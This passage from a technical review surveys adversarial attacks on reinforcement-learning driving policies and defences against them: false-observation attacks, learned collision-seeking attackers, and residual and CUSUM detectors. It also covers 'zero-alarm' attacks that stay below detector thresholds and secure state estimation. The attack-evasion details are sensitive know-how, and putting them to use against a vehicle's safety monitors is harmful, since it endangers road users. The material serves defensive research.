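*Reinforcement learning* finds good decisions by trial and error. Its usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the learning program, or *agent*, observes the state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. For a car, the state could be the gaps and speeds of nearby vehicles, the actions could be keeping the lane or moving left or right, and the reward could be the car's speed minus a penalty for collisions.

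A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between zero and one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

An ordinary MDP with a finite number of states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state. For driving, researchers usually represent the policy as a neural network and train it over many simulated drives. The simulator normally supplies the true state, so a policy trained this way relies on accurate perception, just as the IDM and MOBIL do.

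### A decision process with false observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker to this model. (This is not the Zhang group that reviewed sensor attacks.) In their *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (SA-MDP), the attacker knows the true state $s$ and replaces the observation with $\nu(s)$, which can be any state in the perturbation set $\mathcal{B}(s)$. The agent draws its action from $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$, but the action's consequences depend on $s$. If the true gap is 27 m and the attacker reports 30.5 m, the policy chooses an action suited to 30.5 m and the car carries it out at 27 m.

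The SA-MDP differs from a *robust MDP*, in which the agent observes the true state but the transition probabilities can be the worst in a given set. A robust MDP suits uncertain dynamics, such as those of a car with worn tyres or an unknown load. The SA-MDP also differs from a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), in which observations can be wrong but the probability of each wrong reading is fixed in advance. A POMDP suits satellite-positioning errors that scatter in the same way whatever the car is about to do, but not errors that an attacker chooses after studying the policy.

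Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker always reports the same false observation for a given true state. The lidar attacker described earlier, who increased an offset by 5 cm per frame, breaks this assumption unless the state also includes the current offset. The theory holds for any choice of $\mathcal{B}(s)$, so designers cannot use it to check whether their choice is realistic.

### The worst attack on a fixed policy

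Suppose that training has finished and the policy no longer changes. Its value under the worst possible attacker, $\tilde V(s)$, satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in\mathcal{B}(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\right].$$

The sums give the expected reward if the attacker reports $\hat s$, and the minimum corresponds to the most damaging report. To solve the equation, a program starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Zhang and colleagues proved that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge on a single answer. At a discount factor of 0.99, about 460 passes remove 99 per cent of the initial error.

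An attack on a fixed policy is simple to calculate because the policy is effectively part of the attacker's environment. The attacker then faces an ordinary MDP, where each action is a false observation and each reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

### Why random choices can help

Choosing a good policy is harder, because the attacker adapts to whatever the designer chooses. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has three states and two actions, here called "stay" and "move". Moving takes the agent from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 each time it moves out of state 1 or stays in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker can report any state as any other.

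Without an attacker, the best policy is to move out of state 1 and then stay, which earns a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this policy is worth 100 from any state. An attacker reduces its value to 0 by reporting false states. When the agent is in state 1, the attacker reports state 2, so the agent stays in state 1 and earns no reward. When the agent is in state 2 or 3, the attacker reports state 1, so the agent moves.

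| Policy | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Value from state 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best policy without an attacker, now under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Six of the eight deterministic policies choose differently depending on the report, and the attacker can reduce what each of them earns to zero. The other two ignore the report, so the attacker has no effect on them, but each always makes the wrong choice in at least one state. Tossing a coin also ignores the report, and it earns half the maximum from all three states. No deterministic policy does at least as well from all three.

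The agent can do better with a biased coin than a fair one. If it stays nine times in ten, the values rise to about 61, 66 and 63. But no policy is best from every state at once, so an optimal policy in the usual sense does not exist. To earn the full 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always stay when it receives a report of state 2 or 3. It must also always stay when it receives a report of state 1, or the attacker could use that report to move it out of states 2 and 3. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from state 1.

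A designer can avoid this problem by deciding how much weight to give each starting state. If all three are equally likely, always staying averages 66.7, compared with 50 for the fair coin. The designer of a car's policy has to weigh cases in a similar way, because a policy that is safer when a reported gap is false may be slower when the gap is real.

The example gives the attacker extreme power, since a realistic attack could not make every traffic situation look like every other. It also considers only policies that respond to the latest observation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies that use past observations might do better.

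### The bound on lost value

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attacker can cost a policy. The limit depends on how much a false observation changes the action probabilities. Let $D$ be the largest such change over all states and permitted false observations, measured by *total variation distance*. If a policy changes lanes with probability 0.30 given the true state and 0.36 given the false one, and otherwise keeps its lane, the distance is 0.06. With $R_{\max}$ for the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, the loss from any state is at most

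$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D .$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction is $0.99/0.0001=9{,}900$, so the constant in front of $D$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. But all values lie between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so no attack can ever cost more than $200R_{\max}$. The bound therefore says something new only if

$$D<\frac{200}{19{,}802}\approx 1\%.$$

For the lane-changing example with a distance of 0.06, the bound permits a loss of nearly $1{,}200R_{\max}$, about six times the largest possible loss. If a deterministic policy switches from keeping its lane to changing lanes, $D$ is 1 and the bound is even weaker.

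The limit is just as strict for acceleration. If a policy draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², a distance of 1 per cent corresponds to shifting the mean by only 0.013 m/s². In the earlier car-following example, a gap error of 3.5 m changed the IDM's braking by 0.6 m/s². The bound therefore offers no practical guarantee for a car, but it suggests a way to train the driving policy.

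### Training the policy to change less

If the loss depends on how much false observations change the actions, training can penalise that change. This is *policy regularisation*. For a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty in each state is proportional to

$$\max_{\hat s\in\mathcal{B}(s)}\ \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

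For a single action such as acceleration, the penalty is the squared change in the mean divided by the variance. The designer chooses how heavily to weight the penalty against the ordinary reward. For a choice between separate actions, such as keeping the lane or moving left, a similar penalty discourages changes in the preferred action under attack.

A search for the worst $\hat s$ cannot simply follow the penalty's slope from the true observation, because the penalty is at its minimum of zero there and the slope is also zero. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or calculate an upper limit on how far the network's output can change anywhere in the set.

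The method was tested on simulated robots and video games. In the humanoid robot test, a policy trained with the standard algorithm PPO scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. With regularisation, the scores were 6,624 and 6,074. For a one-legged hopper, regularisation raised the score under attack from 733 to 1,403, less than half its score without an attack.

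Simply training on attacked observations worked badly in these robot tests. A humanoid policy that was attacked in half its training steps scored only 234 even without an attack. One likely reason is that the training attack selected false states that would be bad if they were real, instead of false states that would make the agent act badly in its true state. For instance, a false report of imminent danger may only make a car drive more carefully.

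The tests also show that weak attacks can make a policy look robust. A two-legged walker trained with PPO scored 4,620 without an attack and 4,589 under an attack from earlier research. A stronger attack with the same budget reduced its score to 914. A score under attack therefore measures a policy's robustness only to the attacks that were tried.

For discrete actions, the upper-limit calculation can sometimes prove that no permitted false observation changes the agent's choice. It did so for every frame in the simple video game Pong, but for only 47.5 per cent of frames in another game, RoadRunner. Zhang and colleagues add that a guarantee about the total reward is infeasible in most tasks because the consequences of each action are too complex.

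A policy whose actions change little under perturbation can still be unsafe. If a car should brake at a gap of 27 m but can carry on at 30.5 m, the penalty encourages the policy to take the same action at both distances, whether that is braking or carrying on. A policy that ignored the gap entirely would receive no penalty. The policy has to learn caution from the ordinary reward, which in this method it receives without an attacker present.

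### Learning the attack as well

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained the attacker as well as the policy in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The earlier theory shows that attacking a fixed policy is an ordinary MDP, so standard reinforcement learning can search for the best attack. The attacker needs to run the policy many times but doesn't need its code or internal parameters.

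This attacker also plans ahead. In a simulation of a four-legged robot called Ant, an ordinary PPO policy scored 5,687 without an attack. The strongest earlier attack left the robot almost motionless, with a score of 268. The learned attacker made it run backwards, for a score of −872.

The 2021 paper distinguishes two reasons why a policy may fail. A neural network may respond erratically to small changes in its input, which regularisation can reduce. The decision rule itself may also be fragile. To show this, the researchers used a grid with a target and several traps, and stored the policy in a table rather than a neural network. An attacker who could shift the reported position by one square made the agent enter a trap repeatedly.

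To address the second weakness, they alternated between training the policy against a fixed attacker and training the attacker against the updated policy. When the attacker is fixed, the policy's problem becomes a POMDP, in which past observations can help reveal the true state. In the grid, a controller with only eight memory states almost eliminated the effect of the attack.

Memory helps for the same reason as in set-valued estimation, where a sudden jump in the reported gap could reveal the true gap. A controller can notice the jump only if it remembers the earlier reading. The researchers therefore also trained policies using a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next.

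The table shows the results for Ant and for a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah. Each score under attack is the lowest across six types of attack, and each row reports the policy with median robustness from 21 training runs.

| Training method | Ant, no attack | Ant, attacked | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
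| Regularisation | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Learned attacker, no memory | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| Learned attacker with memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Learned attacker, memory and regularisation | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Regularisation alone protected both robots, but it nearly halved HalfCheetah's score when there was no attack. Combining all three methods gave the best score under attack, with a smaller drop when there was no attack. Memory without adversarial training did not protect Ant, whose score still fell to −513 under attack.

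These are strong results for simulated robots, but alternating training doesn't guarantee that either side finds its best strategy. Ant's score fell by 30 per cent even with the best defence, and a better attacker might lower it further. A car that makes one wrong decision may hit someone, which is more serious than a simulated robot losing points for running slowly.

### From robots to lane changes

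He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this approach to lane changes. Their attacker can test the policy but has no access to its internal workings. It uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses the results so far to predict which perturbation is most worth testing next. During training, a constraint limits how far the worst perturbation found can change the policy. This resembles regularisation, except that the designer sets a limit on the change instead of a penalty for it.

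The researchers tested the policy in random mixed traffic at three densities and report that it drove better and was more robust to false observations. However, an attacker that looks for the largest change in the policy may miss the most dangerous one. Pulling out slightly too early is a smaller change than braking sharply on an empty road, but it may cause a crash.

### An attack at three moments

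In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection to attacks that maximise changes in the policy or minimise its total reward. Such attacks may only make the ride slower or less comfortable. They also usually falsify every observation, although a car turning left across traffic may be in danger for only a few seconds.

Their attacker instead has a limited number of attacks per drive and receives a reward for causing safety violations such as collisions. It can see the policy's observations and actions, but not its code or parameters, and can add a bounded error to the observations. At each step, a learned program takes as input the number of attacks left and the action the car would take without an attack, then decides whether to attack and which action to provoke. Once the attacker has used its last attack, training moves on to a new drive.

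The researchers tested this on an unprotected left turn in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. In most cases, the attacker caused collisions in over 90 per cent of drives with no more than three attacks. By their measure, this was at least 130 per cent more efficient than attacking without a limit. The average error over a whole drive would be a poor measure of an attack like this, just as the average miss rate was a poor guide to whether a car would obey a stop sign.

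This attack alters the numbers the policy receives, so it assumes that the errors have already passed through perception. In a real car, a tracker might smooth away an isolated false reading before it reached the policy. Three steps of false input are enough to defeat these learned policies, but an attacker with a laser might have to sustain the error for much longer to produce them.

### Training against an attacker that wants collisions

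The same group turned to defence in October 2025. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues trained a policy against an attacker that plans over many steps and earns a reward only when the car crashes.

Many earlier methods treat the problem as a *zero-sum game*, in which the attacker gains whatever the car loses. In this study, the car's reward at each step is its speed divided by the maximum speed, minus 1 if it collides. Keeping the car stationary for one step instead of at full speed therefore reduces its reward by 1, the same as the collision penalty, so a zero-sum attacker might learn to slow the car down. In the *general-sum* version, the car keeps this reward and the attacker earns points only for collisions.

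The attacker first chooses a target acceleration for the car, then takes 50 gradient steps to find a false observation that pushes the policy towards it. This requires access to the policy's gradients, so the attacker needs more access than the one in the 2024 study. It can falsify the car's own speed and heading, as well as the distance, direction and speed of six nearby vehicles. The budget limits the error in each number to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05. These limits apply to the policy's numerical inputs, so comparing them with an error in metres requires knowing how the inputs are scaled.

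The IGCARL defence trains the policy under two constraints. The first uses the attacker's estimate of collision risk to discourage dangerous actions when the observation is correct. The second keeps the policy's actions similar under true and false observations. Training raises the weight on a constraint when the policy violates it and lowers the weight when the policy satisfies it by a margin.

The test was again an unprotected left turn in SUMO, with a maximum speed of 15 m/s and an average of one vehicle arriving every two seconds. The comparison included three ordinary learning methods and two "safe" methods that do not account for false observations. It also included DARRL, a 2024 method by He, Huang and Lv that trains against an attacker planning one step at a time. The table shows the percentage of left turns completed without a collision for five of the seven methods, measured over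 200 drives.

| Method | No attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO, ordinary learning | 100.0 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| SAC, ordinary learning | 100.0 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| FNI, safe learning | 100.0 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.0 |
| DARRL, adversarial training | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL, adversarial training | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

PPO and SAC both completed every turn when nobody attacked. Under attack at the smallest budget, SAC completed 99 per cent of turns and PPO completed 41 per cent, with large variation between PPO's runs. A manufacturer that compared them only in normal traffic would have had no reason to prefer either.

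Fan and colleagues say IGCARL improves the success rate by at least 27.9 per cent over the best existing methods. That figure is the relative gain over DARRL at a budget of 0.05, where IGCARL's success rate was 87.2 per cent and DARRL's was 68.2 per cent, a difference of 19 percentage points. At a budget of 0.01, IGCARL did slightly worse than both DARRL and SAC. Without an attack, it drove at an average of 12.57 m/s, about 4 per cent slower than the fastest method, which averaged 13.12 m/s.

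DARRL and IGCARL both did better at a budget of 0.05 than at 0.03, even though the larger budget allows every attack that the smaller one does. If the same policies faced both budgets, the attacker at 0.05 must have missed attacks that would have done more damage than the ones it used. If the researchers trained separate policies for each budget, those trained at 0.05 may have learned a better defence. In either case, 87.2 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the worst case.

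The comparison also favours IGCARL, because the test attacker is the kind it trained against. Fan and colleagues partly address this by also testing the methods under other small perturbations and random noise. IGCARL's acceleration changed less than that of the other methods in these tests, but the tests did not count collisions. Among the other methods, TD3 had the steadiest actions under small perturbations but was one of the worst at avoiding collisions under the main attack, so steady actions do not guarantee safety, as the regularisation argument suggested.

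Adversarial training clearly helps here, since it prevents the collapse seen in the ordinary policies. But IGCARL still crashed in about one turn in four at a budget of 0.03 and one in eight at 0.05. These rates apply to a car under continuous attack by an opponent with access to its software, which should be rare, but they are still far too high for the policy to be a car's only protection.

### The Wisconsin lane-change learner

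Of these methods, the lane-change policy of Kim and colleagues is closest to the problem their report sets out, in which the attack is false gaps and traffic flow is one of the goals. They call it *hierarchical adversarial reinforcement learning* (HARL). It handles *discretionary* lane changes, which a driver makes to go faster, whereas most earlier work on robust learning dealt with compulsory ones such as merging.

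HARL makes decisions at two levels. The upper level, a learned policy, chooses whether to keep the lane or move left or right, but only when the car is travelling at least 0.1 m/s below its desired speed. Otherwise, the car follows the IDM and stays in its lane.

If the policy chooses to change lanes, the lower level decides how, treating the manoeuvre as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a plan and the other responds. The car chooses how long to wait, up to three seconds, and how hard to accelerate or brake before moving. It predicts that the following car in the target lane will respond in the way that best avoids danger and discomfort for itself. After completing the lane change, the car must wait two seconds before considering another.

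The car's reward rises with its speed and falls for hard acceleration or braking, for a dangerously short *time to collision* (below 1.5 seconds), and for disturbing the speeds of cars behind it in the target lane. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the car is closing at 3 m/s on a vehicle 4 m ahead, the time is 1.3 seconds and the penalty applies. If the reported gap is 3.5 m too long, the time appears to be 2.5 seconds.

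This measure misses some hazards. Two cars travelling at the same speed 1 m apart have an infinite time to collision. As printed, the formula also gives an infinite time whenever the other vehicle is faster than the car, even when it is closing in from behind. The simulation may handle following vehicles separately, but they are the main danger in the earlier MOBIL example.

### The attacker and its budget

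During training, the attacker has access to the policy's internal parameters and falsifies the perceived gaps to surrounding vehicles. Kim and colleagues limit the error to 3.5 m, roughly one vehicle length, which they consider large enough to matter but still realistic. The limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so if the attacker changes three gaps equally, each can be wrong by only about 2 m. The attacker does not change the reported speeds, although the earlier examples showed that small speed errors can be more dangerous than gap errors.

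The attacker looks for the false gaps that make the time to collision as short as possible. Starting from no error or from a random error within the budget, it takes five steps in the direction that most increases the estimated danger. Each step is 0.001 times the slope of the danger score. To use the full 3.5 m from a starting error of zero, the slope would have to average

$$\frac{3.5}{5\times0.001}=700$$

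per metre. At a closing speed of 1 m/s, an extra metre of gap changes the time to collision by one second, so the slope would normally be no larger than the weight that the score gives to each second. Unless that weight is in the hundreds, or the program rescales the gaps, the attacker would use only a small part of its budget. A random start could produce larger errors, but five tiny steps would do little to make them the worst possible ones.

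Kim and colleagues do not report how large the errors became, so the "worst-case" attack their policies trained against may have been much weaker than the strongest possible one. This difference can matter a lot. In the walking-robot result, one attack barely affected a policy that another attack with the same budget defeated.

The attacker also cannot affect when the car considers changing lanes, because the researchers assume that this trigger uses reliable signals. The trigger depends only on the car's own speed, which is probably easier to protect than a gap measured by radar. But an attacker who could falsify that speed could suppress useful lane changes or prompt unnecessary ones. When the trigger is inactive, the car receives the true gaps, so the experiment does not test attacks on ordinary car-following.

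### What the ring-road test measured

Kim and colleagues ran the test in SUMO on a three-lane ring road with a maximum speed of 60 km/h. One vehicle in five had a lower desired speed, so faster cars often had reason to change lanes. They compared HARL with a version that ignored the effect on traffic flow and a "policy-only" version that left out the lower-level game, running each with 40 random seeds.

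| Measure | Policy-only | HARL without flow term | HARL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Potential collisions | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Mean speed (m/s) | 7.42 | 7.46 | 7.60 |
| Traffic flow (vehicles per hour) | 2,226 | 2,242 | 2,287 |
| Variation in acceleration (m/s²) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The flow term appears to help. Without it, HARL had more potential collisions and less steady traffic, probably because it took gaps that forced other drivers to react. The average of 0.65 corresponds to 26 potential collisions in 40 runs, but the number varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 1.56). HARL's average of 0.10 and standard deviation of 0.30 are consistent with one potential collision in each of four runs.

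The policy-only version had no potential collisions in 40 runs, which makes it the safest of the three in this test, although that result is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent of runs. It also mostly stayed in its lane. HARL was 0.18 m/s (2.4 per cent) faster and had 2.7 per cent higher traffic flow. The speed difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real, but whether it justifies even a small increase in risk is debatable.

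In another test, Kim and colleagues varied the perturbation budget and chose the attacked car at random from the faster vehicles. HARL averaged fewer than five potential collisions at every budget, which they interpret as stronger robustness. But five would still be many more than the 0.10 in the main comparison, and if the attacker's steps were too small, a larger budget might not have made the attack stronger.

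The researchers also acknowledge that the flow term needs information about the car behind the target-lane follower, which might have to come by radio, and that the model does not include that radio link or attacks on it. They have not yet tested against attackers who know less about the policy, in a wider range of traffic conditions, or with real vehicle data.

The paper reports no results for a policy trained without an attacker. Its three versions differ only in whether they include the lower-level game and the flow term, so comparing them can show the effect of those parts but not of adversarial training. Measuring the effect of adversarial training would require training the same HARL policy on true gaps and testing both policies with and without false gaps. If the policy trained on true gaps also averaged 0.10 potential collisions under attack, then adversarial training would not have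 made the policy safer under attack.

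## The case for detecting corruption and falling back

Wider safety margins and adversarial training change how a car drives on every trip, although attacks should be rare. The alternative is to drive normally while the measurements agree with each other and with how vehicles can move. When they stop agreeing, the car estimates its state from the sensors still considered reliable, or it stops. For this to be safer than continuing to drive, the car must detect the corruption early enough, and the fallback must not itself be too dangerous.

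### Predict, compare, accumulate

Most detectors of this kind use a *residual*, the difference between a measurement and the value that a model predicted for it. The software takes its last estimate $\hat{x}_{t-1}$ and the last control input $u_{t-1}$, predicts the present state, and works out what the sensor should measure:

$$r_t=y_t-C\,(A\hat{x}_{t-1}+Bu_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the last estimated gap was 30 m and the car was closing at 2 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the model predicts a gap of 29.8 m. If the lidar measures 30.1 m, the residual is 0.3 m. Sensor noise and small changes in the lead car's speed cause residuals even without an attack, so suppose their standard deviation is 0.5 m in that case.

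The *chi-squared test* is applied to each moment separately. It squares the residual, divides it by its normal variance and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. For a single measurement, this is equivalent to capping the residual at a set number of standard deviations. With Gaussian noise and ten measurements a second, a limit of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about every 37 seconds. A limit of five, or 2.5 m, gives one about every 48 hours. A sudden jump of 3.5 m exceeds both limits.

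The *CUSUM test* (short for "cumulative sum") also catches smaller residuals that persist. It keeps a running total,

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+|r_t|-b),$$

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold $\tau$. The allowance $b$ has to be larger than the average size of a normal residual, here 0.4 m, or the total would keep growing without an attack. With $b=0.5$ m and $\tau=5$ m, a run of 1 m residuals raises the alarm after about a second, although none of them would trouble the 2.5 m limit.

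Even this test can miss a constant offset, because the tracker gradually shifts its estimate to match. Suppose the tracker moves its estimate by a tenth of each residual. Without noise, a sudden offset of 3.5 m triggers this CUSUM test on the second reading, but an offset of 1.5 m never does, because the residuals shrink before the total reaches 5 m.

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives methods for choosing the thresholds of both tests from the system's dynamics, its Kalman filter, the noise and the false-alarm rate the designer will accept. Zhang and colleagues' review of sensor attacks cites several vehicle detectors based on physical consistency, including SAVIOR (2020) and PhyScout (2024). The comparison of lidar and inertial positions that caught 97 per cent of simulated localisation attacks is also based on physical consistency.

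### Staying below the threshold

The main objection is that an attacker who knows the test can avoid triggering it. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors* calls attacks that do this *zero-alarm attacks* and works out how far they can push a system.

In the example, the attacker makes every reading exactly 0.5 m longer than the tracker predicts. The CUSUM total never rises, but the estimated gap drifts by 5 cm per reading, or 0.5 m/s. This is the slow lidar attack described earlier, which produces an error of 3.5 m after seven seconds. If the car used only the chi-squared test with its 2.5 m limit, the attacker could move the estimate five times as fast and reach 3.5 m in 1.4 seconds.

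Defenders reply that the detector still limits how fast the error can grow, whereas without it the attacker could have added 3.5 m or 35 m at once. Designers therefore know the fastest possible drift and can allow for it, provided something else corrects the estimate from time to time. If an accurate, independent measurement of the gap arrives every two seconds, the drift adds at most 1 m before the car detects it. The attacker can add another 0.5 m, once, by using up the CUSUM threshold. Without independent measurements, the error reaches 30 m within a minute.

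The arithmetic also understates how hard the attack is. To keep each residual at 0.5 m, an attacker outside the moving car has to know what the tracker will predict and control the reading to within a few centimetres. Both would be much easier for an attacker who had broken into the car's internal network.

### The Wisconsin lane-change detector

Kim and colleagues apply the same approach to a whole manoeuvre. Their detector estimates how likely a vehicle is to change lanes, given the reported traffic around it, and compares this with what the vehicle does. If the reported speeds make a lane change look certain and the vehicle stays in its lane, the reports may be false.

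The estimate comes from a *physics-guided neural network*, which combines two models. One is a game between the vehicle and the follower in the target lane. The vehicle can change lanes or stay, and the follower can accelerate to close the gap or slow down to open it. The payoffs depend on the speed the vehicle would gain, the braking each driver would need to avoid a collision, and the vehicle's sideways acceleration. The model finds the equilibrium, where neither driver could do better by changing strategy alone, and converts the difference between their expected payoffs into a probability. The other model is an LSTM, the network with memory described earlier, which learns from sequences of speeds and gaps. Its training penalises disagreement with the recorded lane changes and, with less weight, with the game.

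The data came from cameras along Interstate 24 in Nashville, which recorded human drivers 25 times a second. Kim and colleagues trained the network on 1,028 lane changes from one day. They used 474 from the next day to compare the network with the game model and another 474 from that day as the test set. Adding the game model reduced the mean squared prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.069, but it made detection much less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

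The anomaly score adds up the difference between the predicted probability and the observed behaviour (0 for staying, 1 for changing lanes) over ten frames, or 0.4 seconds. In the main test, the alarm threshold was about 9, so the alarm went off only if the prediction was almost completely wrong for the whole window.

Kim and colleagues simulated two attacks, each on 50 vehicles. For false data injection, they added 10 to 15 per cent to each vehicle's recorded speed. For *denial of service*, which blocks new data, they froze the recorded speed at its last value.

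| Result | False data injection | Denial of service |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks detected (recall) | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Normal lane changes flagged | 22 of 474 | 24 of 474 |
| Overall accuracy | 96% | 95% |
| Detection delay | 0.39 s | over 1 s |

With the best combination of window and threshold, accuracy rose to 99.1 per cent for false data and 97.9 per cent for denial of service, and recall stayed at 100 per cent. These figures are probably optimistic, because that combination seems to have been chosen using the same test trajectories. LightGBM, an existing machine-learning method, was slightly more accurate on false data, at 99.5 per cent, but on denial of service its accuracy was 93.6 per cent and it missed 1.5 per cent of attacks.

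The false-data attack was easy to catch. For a car at 25 m/s, it adds at least 2.5 m/s between two frames 0.04 seconds apart, which implies an acceleration of over 60 m/s². No car can accelerate that fast, so a residual test on speed alone would detect the attack immediately. Kim and colleagues did not test an attacker who raises the speed gradually, which is the case most relevant to the objection about slow drift.

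The false alarms are also more serious than an accuracy of 96 per cent suggests. About one in eleven test trajectories carried an attack. If attacks occurred in only one in 10,000 lane changes, the same detector would raise more than 460 false alarms for every real one. A car that changed lanes 20 times a day would trigger about one false alarm a day. Every test trajectory included a lane change, so the results do not show how often the detector would flag a car that stayed in its lane.

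The detector also needs a second source of information that the attacker cannot tamper with, such as a roadside camera that records what the vehicle actually did. Kim and colleagues intend it mainly for traffic-management centres and fleet operators, and they assume negligible communication delays. A car could run a similar check on nearby vehicles. To check itself, it would need a trustworthy record of its own movements, which is easier to protect than its view of other traffic.

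Kim and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They trained the detector on human drivers, who often drift sideways slightly before changing lanes, and sideways acceleration carries the largest weight in the game model. Automated cars may not drift this way. The detector also ignores car-following, and it can't recognise a denial-of-service attack until the lane change has begun. In their worked example, the alarm comes 1.56 seconds after the attack starts, counting from frame 15. However, they describe the data as freezing at frame 50, so the exact delay is uncertain.

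### A faster result for a different attack

*Cyber-Resilient Data-Driven Event-Triggered Secure Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Mousavi, Tavasoli and colleagues, 2025) reports a detection time of 0.143 seconds. The attacker changes the steering command on its way to the wheels and leaves the sensors alone, so this is an actuator attack, not an adversarial observation.

The controller is *event-triggered*, meaning it receives new state data only when the state has changed enough since the last transmission. An observer treats the false steering amount as one more unknown in the model. If the car turns more than the command should have produced, the observer counts the difference as false steering, and the controller subtracts that amount from its next command.

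Mousavi and colleagues simulated a car at 30 m/s and, after ten seconds, added a false steering signal that swung slowly from side to side. The defence reduced the root-mean-square sideways error from 0.092 m to 0.057 m, close to the 0.049 m without an attack. The false-positive rate was 3.3 per cent and the false-negative rate 2.1 per cent. If the false-positive rate applies to each sample, at 100 samples a second, it would mean about three false alarms every second. This may be tolerable if an alarm triggers a small steering correction, but not if it stops the car.

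The theory requires the false signal to change slowly and stay below a known limit. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack could make the car unstable. The method also depends on uncorrupted sensor readings. If an attacker falsified the measured lane position instead, the observer would attribute the error to the steering, and the controller would correct for a steering attack that was not happening.

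### How far the car travels before the alarm

At 25 m/s, a car covers 3.6 m in 0.143 seconds, 9.8 m in 0.39 seconds and 39 m in 1.56 seconds. This forward distance matters less in a lane change, where the danger depends on how far the car has moved sideways. A typical lane change covers 3.5 m in about four seconds, so a car that detects the problem 0.4 seconds after starting has moved roughly 0.35 m. It is probably still in its lane and can steer back.

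When the lead car brakes hard, the delay is more costly. If false data hides the braking until the detector raises an alarm, the detection delay adds to the response time in the safe-distance formula. In the earlier RSS example, an extra 0.39 seconds raises the response time from 0.5 to 0.89 seconds and the required gap from 30.0 m to

$$22.3+0.8+59.8-39.1\approx 43.7\ \text{m}.$$

Allowing directly for a 3.5 m gap error required only 3.5 m of extra distance, so detection is a poor way to handle small errors that designers can bound. It is more useful against large errors, such as a vehicle disappearing from the perceived state, because no practical margin would be enough for them.

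### Which sensors to believe

An alarm indicates that something is wrong, but not what the car's true state is. *Secure state estimation* is the problem of recovering the true state while some sensors are still under attack. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows when this is possible for a linear system.

The attacker can corrupt at most $q$ of the $p$ sensors, but the false readings can be arbitrarily large or erratic. The set of corrupted sensors stays fixed while the estimator runs, and in the basic model the other sensors have no noise. Traditional fault detection would use a separate residual for each possible combination of failed sensors, but there may be too many. With 20 sensors and 5 under attack, there are 15,504 combinations.

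A vehicle cannot recover its true state when two different states could explain the same sensor readings. When the lidar and radar disagreed by 3.5 m in the earlier example, either reading could have been false, and each explanation required only one corrupted sensor. A third distance sensor would show which reading was false.

In general, let $z$ be the difference between two possible states. The estimator can recover the state after $T$ steps if and only if, for every non-zero $z$,

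$$\left|\operatorname{supp}(Cz)\cup\operatorname{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup\operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\right|>2q .$$

Here "supp" lists the sensors whose readings would differ between the two states at a given step, and the condition counts the sensors that would differ at any of the $T$ steps. If only $2q$ sensors would differ, the attacker can falsify half of them in one state and produce the same data as falsifying the other half in the other state. The condition is therefore equivalent to requiring that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any $2q$ are removed, so it can hold only if the attacker controls fewer than half the sensors.

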